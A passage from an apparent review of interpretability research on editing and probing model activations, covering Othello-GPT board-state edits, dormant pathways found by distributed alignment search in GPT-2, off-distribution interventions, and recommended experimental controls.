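Baldwin also describes a failed edit, probably caused by the edit direction. He trained a model on games in which each player had a favourite corner and chose the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. A probe on the middle layers identified the favourite corner with 99% accuracy, but editing it at a single layer did not change the output. Repeating the edit changed the model's top choice, but the model still ranked the old favourite above other legal moves.

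Two checks suggest that the edit failed because the probe direction partly represented the board. First, a probe trained on the original model, whose training included no games with favourite corners, still reached 93%, presumably because more discs end up near the favourite corner. Second, the edit immediately changed the model's representation of the board, which later layers then restored. The failure shows that this vector was poorly suited to the edit, but the model may still represent the favourite corner elsewhere.

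### Legal moves before the board

One might also expect edits to fail late in an Othello game, because the model has another way to find legal moves. For each game position, Nanda and colleagues compared the lowest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right with the lowest layer at which applying the unembedding gave exactly the N legal moves as the top N. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared at a lower layer than the full board. This became more common towards the end of the game, even when only 90% of the board had to be right.

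Part of the trend may come from the two tests. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a model can come close to the right list by naming the empty squares, which it has identified by the first layer. The probes also read the board less accurately in the endgame. But the model could really be using a shortcut like this. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it might combine EMPTY with simple features, such as whether the player's own discs surround a square.

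Edits to disc colours after move 30 still left only 0.112 errors, so the late predictions evidently depend on those colours. If a shortcut that ignored colour produced these predictions alone, the edits should have had no effect. Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use several mechanisms in parallel, or it may make a simple prediction in the early layers and correct it later using the board.

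The edits don't show which of these explanations is right. They added a direction at every layer, so they changed the disc's colour both before and after the first guess. The shortcut may also use some of the colours, and the average mixes positions where the moves appeared before the board with positions where the board appeared first. A better test would use only positions where the right moves have appeared by, say, layer 4, and edit the board only after that layer. If the final prediction then fits the target board, the later layers must have revised the early guess.

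In either case, successful late edits don't show that the model relies on the board alone, because an edit can override another mechanism that is still present. Li and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude from the Othello evidence that a network can have a world model and still use "a variety of brittle heuristics".

### Success through a dormant pathway

An edit at a good layer can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input x:

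h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output. Suppose we copy the value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The edit appears to succeed completely, but it leaves h₃ unchanged and works by activating h₂, a pathway the network never normally uses.

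Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, where the model uses the order of the two names to find the right one. They used distributed alignment search, which optimises for the direction whose replacement best changes the prediction. They applied it at the last token, to the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8 and to the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each replacement removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

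| What they replaced | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction has no effect on the MLP's output, like h₁ in the toy network. Yet removing it eliminated most of the edit's effect, and replacing all the MLP's activations didn't help at all. The search could even find a direction that worked after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect when they removed the part that three important attention heads don't use.

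This may also explain why ROME can change facts at layers where causal tracing finds little. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME weight change is close to an edit along one direction of the MLP's activations. That edit had almost no effect without its disconnected part.

The group that developed distributed alignment search disagrees in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They object to the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about distributed representations. They argue that even h₃ would fail the test. Removing the disconnected part of the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that an edit along it produces 1.8 instead of 5.

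That number depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Replacing the value along a direction requires a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also gives 5 at length 1, so the test can't tell the two apart in this toy network. This is a problem with the example, but not the one that Wu and colleagues describe.

The critics' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP edit made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which the critics consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a large shift from one of them matters even if the answer stays the same. The critics also object that, for facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair and didn't test it on others, so it may only produce one answer.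 This objection doesn't apply to the name experiments, which included tests on new names and sentences.

Despite the dispute, the two groups agree on where to edit. Wu and colleagues also found the name order in the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, where their edit succeeded in about 70% of cases. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because every update at a position passes through it.

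The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem. They change the residual stream, and the researchers trained the probes to read the board, not to change the output. Othello also has many possible answers, whereas in a task with two names, any push toward the right one looks like success. Because the legal moves differ from board to board, a dormant pathway that got 1,000 cases right would have to compute legality itself.

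The final layer is an exception. Othello-GPT's unembedding turns 512 numbers into 60 scores, so at least 452 dimensions have no effect on the scores except through normalisation. A probe can still decode the board state from those dimensions, and a direction optimised to change the output could combine them with a component that changes the scores directly.

### Vectors the model never produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) extend the warning to any edit that takes a vector outside its normal range. In their example, a tiny network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and there are two kinds of B input. Adding the average difference between the classes made the network label both kinds as A. For one kind, the edit worked through a unit that real A inputs also use, but for the other it worked through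 a unit that no real input activates. Although the label was A in both cases, the abnormal activity could produce a third class in a slightly different context.

Adding a probe direction is a similar operation, so this could happen in a board-game model. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit moves the vectors from their normal range, and testing the edit in varied contexts.

A board edit can't stay entirely within the normal range. In an ordinary run the moves determine the board, so the model wouldn't compute a vector that contradicts the moves it was given. Li and colleagues recommend testing a world model on vectors that no input produces, because only such tests can separate the representation from everything that normally goes with it. A sensible compromise is to change the encoding of the disc only as much as the test requires and keep the rest of the vector as normal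 as possible.

### Controls for a convincing study

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with removal, tests of single paths, new prompts and control edits to unrelated states. For edits at different layers and positions, a convincing study would include these controls:

- Edit after each layer separately, including the last, and run a version of any repeated edit that stops below the top.
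- Make the same edit to a different square, which should change the moves that depend on that square and leave the others alone. *MetaOthello* did the equivalent for its path between two games. Steering the path moved ordinary Othello's share of the moves legal in only one game from 0.48 to 0.68 or 0.01, depending on the direction. Steering the second most important head in layer 5 left the share unchanged.
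- Remove the information as well as replacing it, and score the cases that depend on it separately.
- Choose the direction, layer and strength on one set of games and test them on another. Report results by move number, since an average can hide an effect that fades.
- Measure how unusual the edited vectors are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags a vector if its Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each direction normally varies, exceeds 2. That is too strict for a whole residual-stream vector, because an ordinary one with 512 dimensions has a distance of about √512, or 23. Unedited vectors from other games would give a better threshold.
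- Try the method on an untrained model, especially if it uses a nonlinear probe. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that edits through flexible nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this problem.
- Repeat the experiment on several separately trained models. *MetaOthello* trained each of its models only once, so the layers where its edits worked could differ in another training run.
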